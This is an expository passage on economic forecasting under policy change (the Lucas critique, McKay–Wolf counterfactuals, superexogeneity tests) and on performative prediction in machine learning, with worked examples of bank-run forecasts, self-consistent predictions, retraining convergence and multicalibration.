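Leeper and Zha's simulations gave the following effects on output after four years, measured in standard deviations of the normal direct effect:

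| Intervention | Direct effect | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 a month for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.33 a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 0.67 a month for 48 months, with high-growth periods lasting 1 year on average instead of 10 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 0.67 a month for 48 months, with more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, people become almost certain that the high-growth regime has arrived. The two effects cancel, so the adviser's forecast of higher output is completely wrong. The second intervention has the same total size and convinces people even faster, but they change their minds again as soon as it stops. Four years later the adviser's forecast is nearly right, though it would have been a poor guide to the first few months.

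For the last row, Leeper and Zha based the regimes on American data, with money growth of 6.4 percent in one and 9.4 percent in the other. The measure still gives a warning, but it is false because people's beliefs hardly change and because people have less to react to when the regimes are similar. A high value is therefore a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't prove that the forecast will fail.

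Leeper and Zha then fitted a VAR to monthly American data from 1959 to 1998. They found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that these can still change the economic outlook enough to matter. This supports Sims about everyday decisions, provided people judge the central bank mainly by what it does. If a government announces a new regime and people believe it, their behaviour can change before there is any unusual shock to measure. The measure can also mislead if people already doubt that the current regime will last.

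### Modelling only what the question needs

Jacob Marschak, whose sales tax example appeared earlier, suggested a way to make the dispute matter less, which Heckman named *Marschak's maxim*. Under this maxim, an economist should look for only the combination of parameters that a policy question requires, which is often much easier to find than the full structure.

In Marschak's market, buyers want 100 − 2P units and sellers offer 2P. If the government charges a fixed tax of t on each unit, the price that sellers receive falls by t/2. Someone who has watched a tax of 4 lower this price by 2 can predict that a tax of 8 will lower it by 4, without knowing either curve. But they can't use the same evidence to predict the shortage caused by a price ceiling 5 below the market price. With these curves, the shortage is 20 units. If the 2 in both curves were a 5, the shortage would be 50, even though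 half of the tax would still fall on sellers.

Leeper and Zha's VAR follows the maxim. It identifies only the demand for money and the central bank's behaviour and leaves the rest of the economy in reduced form, so it can be used to answer fewer questions. Deciding which combination of parameters will stay the same also requires some theory, so following the maxim reduces the disagreement about structure but doesn't remove it.

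In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) showed that for a large family of models, economists can predict the effects of a new policy rule from the measured effects of shocks to the old one. To do this, economists need to know how the economy responds to a surprise change in policy today and to news today about policy at each later date.

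Suppose a central bank always sets its interest rate at half the inflation rate (both measured as differences from normal). A rise in oil prices pushes inflation up by 2 points this year and 1 point next year, so the interest rate rises by 1 and then 0.5. How would inflation and the interest rate have responded to the same oil shock if the bank had matched inflation one for one?

Past surprises show that an extra point on this year's interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 this year and 0.3 next year. News that next year's rate will be a point higher lowers inflation by 0.5 this year and 0.6 next year. If the bank adds a surprise of size a and news of size b when the oil shock arrives, the outcome is

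this year: interest rate 1 + a, inflation 2 − 0.5a − 0.5b

next year: interest rate 0.5 + b, inflation 1 − 0.3a − 0.6b.

Under the new rule, the interest rate must equal inflation in both years. Solving for this doesn't require anyone's preferences and gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, so both rates are 1.6 this year and 0.7 next year.

This avoids the Lucas critique by assuming that households and firms respond to the interest rates they expect, regardless of whether a given path comes from a new rule or from the old rule plus some surprises and news. The news is essential because if the bank instead enforced the new rule with a fresh surprise every year, people would see the right interest rates but would never have expected them.

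The result also requires the economy to be approximately linear, so that economists can scale the measured responses up or down and add them together. The result can fail for a large reform, or when interest rates are near zero and cannot fall much further. It also fails in Lucas's economy of separate markets, where a new rule that makes inflation more erratic changes how suppliers respond, even if the expected path of policy stays the same.

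The main practical limit is a lack of evidence. Economists have good measurements of only a few kinds of policy shock, and hardly any of news about policy several years ahead. McKay and Wolf suggest using the combination of measured shocks that comes closest to enforcing the new rule.

### Looking for breaks in the data

Each of these positions makes a claim about what stays constant, so one could test them by checking what changed when policy changed in the past. In *Exogeneity* (1983), Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard supplied the concept for such a test. Suppose an equation predicts y from x. Roughly, x is *superexogenous* if one can estimate the equation without modelling the process that generates x, and if the equation's parameters stay the same when that process changes.

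In the subsidy example, data that include a change of regime would show whether firms forecast the subsidy or spend nine tenths of it out of habit. If the subsidy's own coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the spending equation stays the same, the habit theory was right and x is superexogenous. If the spending equation changes too, firms were forecasting.

Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the literature that cited Lucas for evidence that the critique mattered in real data, and found almost none. But that may be because the tests are weak. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique held by construction, and found that superexogeneity tests usually failed to detect it in samples of realistic length.

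Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, compared models with explicit expectations to models that used only past data. If Lucas's followers were right, the models with explicit expectations should have been more stable through changes in American monetary policy. Some of them were less stable, and they also fitted the data worse. This is evidence against those particular models, but it doesn't show that expectations are unimportant, because a model can include expectations and still describe them badly.

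Estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour had changed a great deal, yet tests on reduced-form models often found no break. Glenn Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005) argues that both findings could be correct, because in plausible forward-looking models a policy shift as large as those in the historical record changes the reduced-form equations only slightly. On this view, the Lucas critique is valid in principle but has had little practical effect.

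Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, replied that Fed policy changed in kind around 1980, not just in degree. If a central bank raises its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises. People who expect inflation then spend more, which can cause the inflation they expected. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimate that the Fed's response to each extra point of inflation was only slightly above one point for much of the period before the mid-1970s, and sometimes below it, but reached six points in one quarter of the early 1980s.

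In Lubik and Surico's simulations, crossing this threshold changed both the coefficients of the reduced-form equations and the size of their random errors. Standard tests assume the size of the errors is constant, which makes a change in the coefficients harder to detect. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the tests found evidence of instability. Their reply is convincing for policy changes that cross such a threshold, but Rudebusch may still be right about smaller changes.

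### When a forecast survives a new policy

A forecaster who has learned only from data under the old policy can thus do better than Lucas's examples suggest. Forecasts are safest when they rely on a relationship that does not depend on what people expect the government to do, especially if that relationship has already held through a clear change of policy. A forecast can also stay accurate because the public has no reason to think that anything has changed, as with many routine decisions, and with secret rule changes while they stay secret.

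The size of a policy action is a poor guide to whether the forecast will hold. Suppose the subsidy is at its usual level of zero, and the government pays out 10 this month. If firms take this for an ordinary shock, they expect 9 next month and spend 9, as the old equation predicts. If the government has convinced them that it is a one-time payment, they expect nothing next month and spend nothing, but the equation still predicts 9 because its inputs, including the payment, are the same.

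Even then, the old forecast may be useful. Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, showed that under assumptions like those above, a forecaster can use good reduced-form forecasts made under the old rule, together with the effects of policy shocks, to work out how the economy would develop under a different rule. The forecaster need not know which shocks are currently hitting the economy. But passive forecasting can't reveal the effects of policy shocks. Those have to be estimated from occasions when policy moved for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, or derived from a model of how people would respond.

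## What a sequence predictor learns from data it did not influence

A sequence predictor trained on old bank records has much the same limitation as the economists' fitted equations. Suppose a developer trains one on thousands of banks, using data from years when nobody published forecasts, and it learns that banks with a certain kind of loan book suffer a run in 15 percent of months. This probability is a reduced-form relationship, and releasing the predictor's outputs is a change of policy. To forecast correctly after the release, the predictor would need the reaction function, g(q) = 0.15 + 0.25q, but its training data cover only one point on that line. If it publishes 0.15, the risk rises to 0.1875.

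The reaction function may not be policy-invariant either. Depositors who have lived through several false alarms may pay less attention to the next one, which would shrink the 0.25.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out how much a model's loss increases when it ignores the effect of published predictions on outcomes. In their simplest case, the outcome is the sum of a function of the inputs, α times the published prediction, and noise. If someone fits a model while one predictor is publishing and uses it while another is, the change increases the expected squared loss by α² times the average squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. For the bank, α is 0.25. Going from silence (which counts as zero) to an announcement of 0.15 makes the old model wrong by 0.0375 and adds only 0.0014 to the avoidable part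 of the loss. Going from silence to 0.8 makes it wrong by 0.2 and adds 0.04. A developer can safely ignore the reaction if readers hardly respond, or if the new predictor publishes much the same numbers as the old one.

### When old records reveal the reaction

Ten times as many records from the years without forecasts would make the estimate of the 0.15 more precise but would contain no information about the 0.25. Records from a period with published forecasts are more promising, though they may not be enough.

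Suppose a newspaper used to publish a forecast for every bank, and always announced twice the bank's share of bad loans, x. The true risk of a run is

0.1 + 0.5x + 0.25q,

which for a bank with 10 percent bad loans is the familiar 0.15 + 0.25q. Because q was always 2x, the records show a risk of 0.1 + x. This fits the true rule, but it fits equally well if forecasts have no effect and bad loans matter twice as much, or if only the forecasts matter and the risk is 0.1 + 0.5q. These theories disagree as soon as a new oracle departs from the newspaper's formula. If it announces 0.6 for the bank with 10 percent bad loans, the true risk is 0.30, but the theory without forecast effects gives 0.20 and the theory with nothing else gives 0.40.

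Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the published prediction is a fixed function of the inputs, nobody can separate the prediction's effect on the outcome from the inputs' effect using the data alone. The problem is harder still if nobody recorded the predictions, and standard machine learning datasets rarely include them.

The most reliable remedy is random variation. If the newspaper had added noise to each forecast, similar banks would have received different forecasts, and comparing those banks would reveal the forecasts' effect, at least over the range that the noise covered. But few people would want a newspaper to publish random warnings about banks. Similarly, regulation keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random to see who repays.

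A cut-off can also partly separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the loans. If the newspaper rates banks only as "safe" or "risky", then banks just on either side of the cut-off have nearly identical loans but different ratings, so a jump in runs there is probably an effect of the rating. Extending the result to banks far from the cut-off requires assuming that loans and ratings contribute separately to the risk. It also helps if the newspaper's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the loans. If the formula includes x² and the direct effect is linear, any curve in the data must come from the forecasts. This works only if the analyst is right that the direct effect is linear.

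To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took American census data on income and added simulated reactions to predictions. They trained models that received the old predictions as an extra input, then tested them under a very different predictor. When the old predictions were a simple linear function of the other inputs, the model made larger errors with the extra input than without it, because it attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When the old predictions were noisy, rounded or a nonlinear function of those inputs, the model did as well as one trained under the new predictor, and a little noise was enough to achieve this.

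With limited data, errors still grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so the paper recommends changing a deployed predictor gradually. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses a similar argument for modest interventions when policy comparisons are estimated from past data. The analysis of predictors also assumes that a prediction about one person affects only that person, but a forecast about one bank may well frighten depositors at another.

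A predictor might also work out the reaction without any record of similar forecasts. If its dataset is broad enough to show how depositors have responded to rumours, newspaper stories and statements by central banks, a capable model could infer how they would respond to an oracle. Marschak's sales tax calculation relied on the same kind of inference. The inference depends on the assumption that depositors will treat the oracle like a rumour or a central bank, which old records can't confirm.

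### Guarantees for passive and active settings

The mathematical theory of sequence prediction offers remarkably strong guarantees, but they depend on the sequence being passive. Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every computable process that might be generating the data, and gives more weight to processes with shorter programs. No computer can run it exactly. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents Solomonoff's bound on its errors. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an infinite sequence of yes-or-no observations, have an expected total of at most

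½ · ln 2 · K,

apart from a constant. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, this is about 347. Every prediction that is off by more than 0.1 uses up at least 0.01 of the total, so on average the predictor will make fewer than about 35,000 such errors, however long it runs.

The word "passive" also comes from Hutter, who wrote in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it". The predictor's score may still depend on its predictions, as a weather forecaster's does.

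The bound can fail for Bob, the rebel who does the opposite of whatever he hears he will probably do. The theorem doesn't apply to him because his choices depend on the predictions. Suppose a predictor tells Bob every morning how likely he is to drink tea. He drinks coffee if the probability is above 0.5 and tea if it is below 0.5, so the prediction is off by at least 0.5 every day. The total squared error therefore grows by at least 0.25 a day forever, even though Bob's rule would fit in a very short program.

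Hutter shows that no comparable guarantee is possible for systems that choose actions to earn rewards. In one example, an agent's first action takes it permanently to "heaven", where it receives a reward at every step, or to "hell", where it never receives any. Nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where, so whichever action the agent chooses might lead to hell, and it finds out only when it can no longer leave.

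In a milder example, only one of many outputs is correct, and the agent can find it only by trying them. If specifying the correct output takes 20 bits, there are roughly a million candidates, and an unlucky agent makes roughly a million errors. For a passive sequence of the same complexity that follows a fixed rule, the bound is about 28 errors.

If a system treats its own outputs as inputs to its predictions, its probabilities still converge to the true ones for the outputs it produces, but Hutter points out that they need not converge for the outputs it could have produced instead. An oracle that has only announced numbers below 0.2 may predict very accurately what follows those announcements and still be badly wrong about what would follow 0.6. It also can't safely test 0.6, because a bank might fail after the announcement, and the oracle couldn't then try a different number for that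 bank.

### Mistaking a guess for an expert's choice

A predictor's own outputs can mislead it even if nothing in the world reacts to them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. A model learns from records of experts who had inside knowledge, but the records show only which box each expert opened and what was in it. The experts in the paper's example are always right, but the same reasoning applies if they are right 90 percent of the time.

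When the model sees that an expert has chosen box 1, it should conclude that the probability of the prize being there is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

This is correct as long as experts do the choosing. Now suppose a developer has the model choose by generating the next entry in the record. The experts chose each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. This pick enters the record in the same form as an expert's, so the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the prize being in box 1. The true probability is still 50 percent. The model's expected squared loss, which was 0.09 when experts chose, is now 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50 percent to each box.

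The solution is to treat the pick as an intervention. An expert picks box 1 with probability 0.9 if the prize is there and 0.1 if it isn't, which is why an expert's pick is evidence. A random pick has probability 0.5 in both cases, so the calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

If the model makes a series of choices, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The experts play the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and treats this as an expert's choice. The odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, go up by a factor of six. If machine 3 then pays nothing, the odds go down by a factor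 of three, which still leaves them twice as high as before the model played and lost.

In three simulated runs of twenty rounds each, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of them when it treated its own choices as evidence. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains why the model gets stuck when it treats its choices as evidence.

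The error disappears if the model has all the information the experts had, and it may be negligible if the model has most of it. More records of the same kind don't help, because the model already predicts the experts as well as possible without the missing information. A language model that infers an infection from its own prescription, as in the earlier example, makes the same mistake.

### Counterfactual teaching

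Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. For the two boxes, it would work as follows. The trainer hides the prize and tells an expert, but not the model, where it is. The model gives a probability for each box the expert might choose, then draws its own choice from those probabilities and opens that box. The expert then reveals which box they would have opened. The model's penalty is the log loss on the expert's choice, whichever box the model opened. The model also receives an ordinary log loss for predicting what is in the box it opened. Because it picks at random and finds the prize only half the time, it learns to predict a 50 percent chance of finding the prize after its own pick.

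In longer tasks, the method trains the model to imitate what an expert would do next while learning only from the results of its own past actions. This requires an expert who has the hidden information and can respond during training to situations the model creates. Recordings can't replace this expert. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. The trainer could switch to a recording in which an expert opened box 1, but that expert probably did so because the prize was there, which brings back the original error. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would have this flaw. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and thought a solution would need assumptions about what the experts knew.

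The method also gives the model more to learn, because a choice the model made and the same choice made by someone else have different implications and so act as different symbols. With three yes-or-no entries, there are 64 possible histories instead of 8. In a conversation where either party might produce any given word, the model would need training on each word both as its own and as the other party's.

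In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested retraining a model on its own actions and their results, a remedy that needs no expert. The model had first learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by studying players who knew the code. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The lock always opened once these players had set the last five switches, so the model expected it to open after its own guesses too. Retraining reduced a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, which makes sense because retraining doesn't supply the missing digits.

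This remedy has a safety drawback because it lets the results of a model's outputs shape the next version of the model. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude that feedback, but they still want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own released answers. It would therefore have to infer those effects from a fixed dataset.

### Learned models of an economy under new policies

Measuring how badly a learned model fails under a new policy requires an economy where the right answer is known. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) built DSGE-Gym, a benchmark of eight simulated economies ranging from an 11-variable textbook model to a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. A *world model* predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Xu trained several kinds of learner in each economy to predict the next quarter's variables from the current ones and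 the coming shocks.

Xu also restates the Lucas critique as a proposition about world models. Suppose the current state, the government's action and a random shock determine the next state by a rule G, and policy matters only through the action. A model that has learned G can predict the effects of a new policy by putting in the new actions. A model that has learned only which states usually follow which implicitly assumes the old actions, so its predictions will be wrong by the difference the new actions make. For example, under any tax policy, next year's public debt is this year's debt plus the deficit. A model that has learned this rule can apply it to a new deficit, but one that has learned only that debt grows by 2 percent a year will keep predicting 2 percent.

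The proposition holds exactly only for quantities like debt and capital, which past decisions determine. Prices and investment depend on what people expect future policy to be, so G changes with the policy. Most of Lucas's examples are of this type. Xu argues that handling them requires solving the structural model again under the new policy. That seems too strong, since McKay and Wolf's method can predict outcomes under the new policy from the measured effects of policy shocks, at least in approximately linear economies.

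The table below gives the errors of a linear regression and a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) after a change of policy, in units of the variables' normal variation. "Old policy" learners trained only on data from before the change. "Varied" learners trained on the same amount of simulated data from a range of policies, including some larger shocks.

| Change of policy | Linear, old policy | Linear, varied | Transformer, old policy | Transformer, varied |
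|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response to inflation by the central bank | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Tighter control of public debt and spending | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Interest rates that respond to the exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
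| A new carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower costs for new firms | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response to inflation, 230 variables | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Under the old policy, the learners' errors had been between about 0.004 and 0.08. Under new policies, the largest errors came when the policy moved the economy to levels it had not reached before, such as a permanently higher rate of unemployment. When the central bank responded more strongly to inflation, the economy stayed closer to its earlier levels and the errors were much smaller, even though the central bank's rule works largely through expectations, as in Lucas's argument. The small errors fit Rudebusch's view that many policy shifts change the reduced-form equations only slightly. The large ones may come more from unfamiliar conditions than from changes in how people respond.

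Adding economic structure directly did not help. Xu tried a linear approximation of the true model in the economy with government spending. Under shocks five times the normal size, its error was about 0.8, twice that of a simple neural network with no economics built in. Penalising the neural network for violating the economy's equilibrium conditions within each period made no difference. The network already satisfied those conditions on ordinary data, and the conditions don't constrain how households weigh the present against the future.

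The varied data helped much more, but not in every case. In the 230-variable economy, they made the transformer's predictions worse, apparently because it was too small to learn so many situations at once. In the economy with a carbon tax, they raised the transformer's error under very large shocks from 4.4 to 6.5.

These gains are also less impressive than they look, because the policies in the varied data spanned the ones in the test. The structural model had already been used to calculate the effects of such policies, and the learners reproduced those results rather than predicting the effects of an unfamiliar policy. Xu acknowledges this, and has not yet tested whether varied data from a source without any economic theory would do as well. The simulated data were also correct by construction, because they came from the same model that provided the test. A model of a real economy may be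 wrong. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a model that fitted the data extremely well still ranked the policies incorrectly.

A developer could use the same approach for the bank oracle by simulating depositors who read forecasts and training the oracle on the results. The oracle would then learn the reaction function the developer assumed. If simulated depositors raise the risk by 0.1 for each unit of announced probability and real ones raise it by 0.25, the oracle will learn 0.1, and more simulated data will only increase its confidence in that value.

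## Predictions that stay true after they are announced

Even an oracle that knows the reaction function perfectly has to publish some number, and publishing it changes the risk it describes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that this makes public economic forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it, and that economic theory and statistics alone could not solve the problem.

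Two papers replied in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered forecasts that lead voters to join the winning side or rally to the losing one. All three accepted that a published forecast changes the outcome. But a forecaster who allows for the change may be able to find a *self-consistent prediction*, one that is still correct after its announcement. For the bank, such a number must satisfy

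q = 0.15 + 0.25q,

which gives q = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. If the oracle announces 20 percent, the depositors' reaction raises the risk from 15 to 20 percent, and the announcement is correct.

### Crossing the diagonal

Simon's argument that such a number exists can be drawn in a square, with the announced probability running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of g runs from g(0) on the left edge to g(1) on the right edge. The diagonal starts at the bottom of the square and ends at the top, so g(0) can't be below it and g(1) can't be above it. If the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must therefore touch the diagonal, and the announcement is correct wherever it does.

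The difference g(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1, so if g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some q from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several forecasts at once.

The argument works for self-defeating forecasts too. Suppose a navigation service announces a probability q of a jam, and the road then jams with probability 1 − q. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5, which is correct but not much help to a driver. So Morgenstern was wrong that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, at least when the reaction is continuous. The 1954 papers did not show how to find such a forecast without knowing the reaction function, or that it would be useful.

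The graph may also have a jump in it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, gives the example of an event that happens exactly when the forecast is below one half, like Bob the rebel's morning tea. The graph runs along the top of the square to the middle, then drops to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so no announcement is correct.

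Jumps like this arise when someone acts on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that schools with graduation forecasts often help only the students whose forecast falls below a fixed number. A school district that applies one such rule produces a jump, while thousands of depositors with different cut-offs would probably produce a nearly smooth curve.

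### Reaching the answer by retraining

In the bank example, a developer can approach 0.20 by retraining the predictor repeatedly, without knowing the reaction function. The first predictor announces 0.15, which, as before, raises the risk to 0.1875. After retraining on data from this period, the predictor announces 0.1875, which raises the risk to 0.1969. The next version announces 0.1969, and the risk becomes 0.1992. Each round reduces the distance to 0.20 to a quarter of what it was, because the slope of the reaction function is 0.25.

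Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and retraining fits the next model to that data. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data its deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. If a model can output any probability for a single event and is scored with a proper scoring rule, it is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. A more restricted model can be stable and still make systematic errors, as long as no other model of the same form makes smaller ones.

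The theorem depends on three quantities. If the *sensitivity* is ε, changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. For a yes-or-no event, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so ε = 0.25 for the bank.

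The other two conditions describe the loss. The loss is *jointly smooth* with constant β if its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. It is *strongly convex* with constant γ if it curves upward in the parameters at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ² everywhere. Together, these two conditions keep the best-fitting model from moving far when the data change a little.

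If εβ/γ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. Squared loss for a single probability has β = γ = 2, so the ratio for the bank is 0.25, which matches the arithmetic above. Retraining converges because each round shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, and repeating such a step always leads to a single point.

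The condition is easier to meet if some of the data don't react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) showed that if at least a share α of the data is unaffected by the model, the ratio is multiplied by 1 − α. Retraining can therefore tolerate twice the sensitivity if half the data are passive. However, the passive half may still drift for other reasons, and the stable model would then change too.

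Retraining can fail if any of the three assumptions fails. In the road example, the ratio is exactly 1, and a service that first announces 0.3 will then alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, never reaching the correct answer between them. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below one half, the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction to the model can keep repeated retraining from converging. Suppose the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is θ/1000, and the loss is yθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and retraining on that y gives θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1. The model keeps alternating between −1 and 1, although θ = 0 would be stable.

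### Randomised forecasts

When no single number is correct, a forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below one half, the forecaster could randomly announce 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The event would happen half the time, and the average forecast would be 0.4995.

This is *calibration* only in a weak sense. Strictly, a forecaster is calibrated if events happen 30 percent of the time when it announces 0.3, and likewise for every other number. But here the event always follows an announcement of 0.499 and never follows one of 0.5, so a reader who distinguished the two could predict it perfectly.

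Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to obtain such forecasts for any reaction at all. Each case has features x, such as a bank's size and loans, which the forecast does not affect. The outcome y can depend in any way on x and on the announced probability p. A list of tests c(x, p), with values between −1 and 1, determines what counts as a valid forecast. The forecaster passes a test if the average of

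c(x, p)(y − p)

is close to zero. If c is always 1, passing means that the average forecast matches the overall frequency. If c is 1 for small banks and 0 for others, the forecasts also have to be right on average for small banks. The name for passing a whole list of these tests is *multicalibration*.

Perdomo reduces the problem to a game that looks harder. In each round, the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule, and an opponent who can see the resulting forecast chooses the outcome, perhaps to make the forecaster fail. Existing algorithms keep the total error on every test from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also covers depositors, because they too act after seeing the forecast, and they aren't trying to make it fail.

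One such algorithm, K29, comes from Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For each probability p it might announce, it adds up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present ones. A positive total means forecasts like this one have been too low. If the total is positive at p = 1, the algorithm announces 1, and if the total is negative at p = 0, it announces 0. Otherwise it announces a p where the total is zero. Whatever happens next, the new error can't increase an existing bias in similar forecasts, so the errors accumulate slowly.

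That zero exists by the same pencil argument, applied now to a curve the programmer chose. The weights have to vary continuously with p, but the depositors' reaction doesn't have to, so the result needs no smoothness assumption about the world.

After n rounds, the algorithm has used n forecasting rules. The finished predictor picks one of them at random each time it makes a forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test is at most

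R(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where R(n) is the algorithm's guarantee for the total error in the game and |C| is the number of tests. Because R(n) grows like √n, the error falls like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many published forecasts. No method can beat this rate in general, since even estimating the bias of an ordinary coin is subject to it. With K29, 100 tests and 95 percent confidence, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 after about 44,000 forecasts. The actual error may be much smaller.

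The guarantee is only as good as the tests. If the only test is the overall average, which is the standard Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers, K29 becomes a crude rule that announces 1 if past forecasts have not been too high in total, and 0 otherwise. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below one half, this rule produces 1, 0, 1, 0, as retraining did. Every forecast is then as wrong as possible, even though the average is exactly right.

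A longer list of tests doesn't fully solve this. In Perdomo's counterexample, the true probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 the other half. These forecasts pass every test that varies continuously with p, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small. But their squared loss is about 0.25, the same as for predicting a fair coin and about the highest possible in this example. Always announcing 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time and give a loss of 0.01. Always announcing 1 would give the same loss.

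Someone who looked only at the data would conclude that the event was highly random and that the forecaster was describing it honestly. They could not tell that the forecasts were keeping it random.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it would itself bring about. Checking whether a model is stable instead involves testing every alternative on the data brought about by the model being checked.

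For the bank, the expected squared loss from announcing q is

g(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − g(q))q² = 0.15 − 0.05q + 0.5q².

This is lowest at q = 0.05, where the loss is 0.149, compared with 0.16 at the stable forecast of 0.20. The announcement of 0.05 is false, but it scores better because runs become rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. (Whether an oracle trained for accuracy would announce such a number depends on its incentives.)

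Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of switching models into *learning* (doing better on the current data) and *steering* (moving the data to where the loss is lower). If the bank's oracle currently announces 0.20, switching to 0.05 would raise the loss on the current data from 0.16 to 0.1825. Steering would then lower the loss by 0.034, so the switch would reduce the loss overall. A developer who only retrains on the latest data will never discover this improvement.

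Steering can also favour exaggeration. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half, the stable forecast is 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.83, which raises the chance of heads to 0.77 but still overstates it.

The same paper proved that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the bank, the bound is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.15. The bound is small when the reaction is weak, but it can easily be as wide as the whole range of possible models.

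Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can even be the worst one available. For example, suppose the depositors are more nervous, and the risk of a run is 0.1 + 0.8q. The ratio in the convergence theorem is 0.8, so retraining converges to the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5. An oracle that starts by announcing 0 has a loss of 0.10. After one round of retraining it announces 0.1 and its loss is 0.154, and after another it announces 0.18 and its loss is 0.189. The loss keeps rising towards 0.25, the highest that any announcement can produce.

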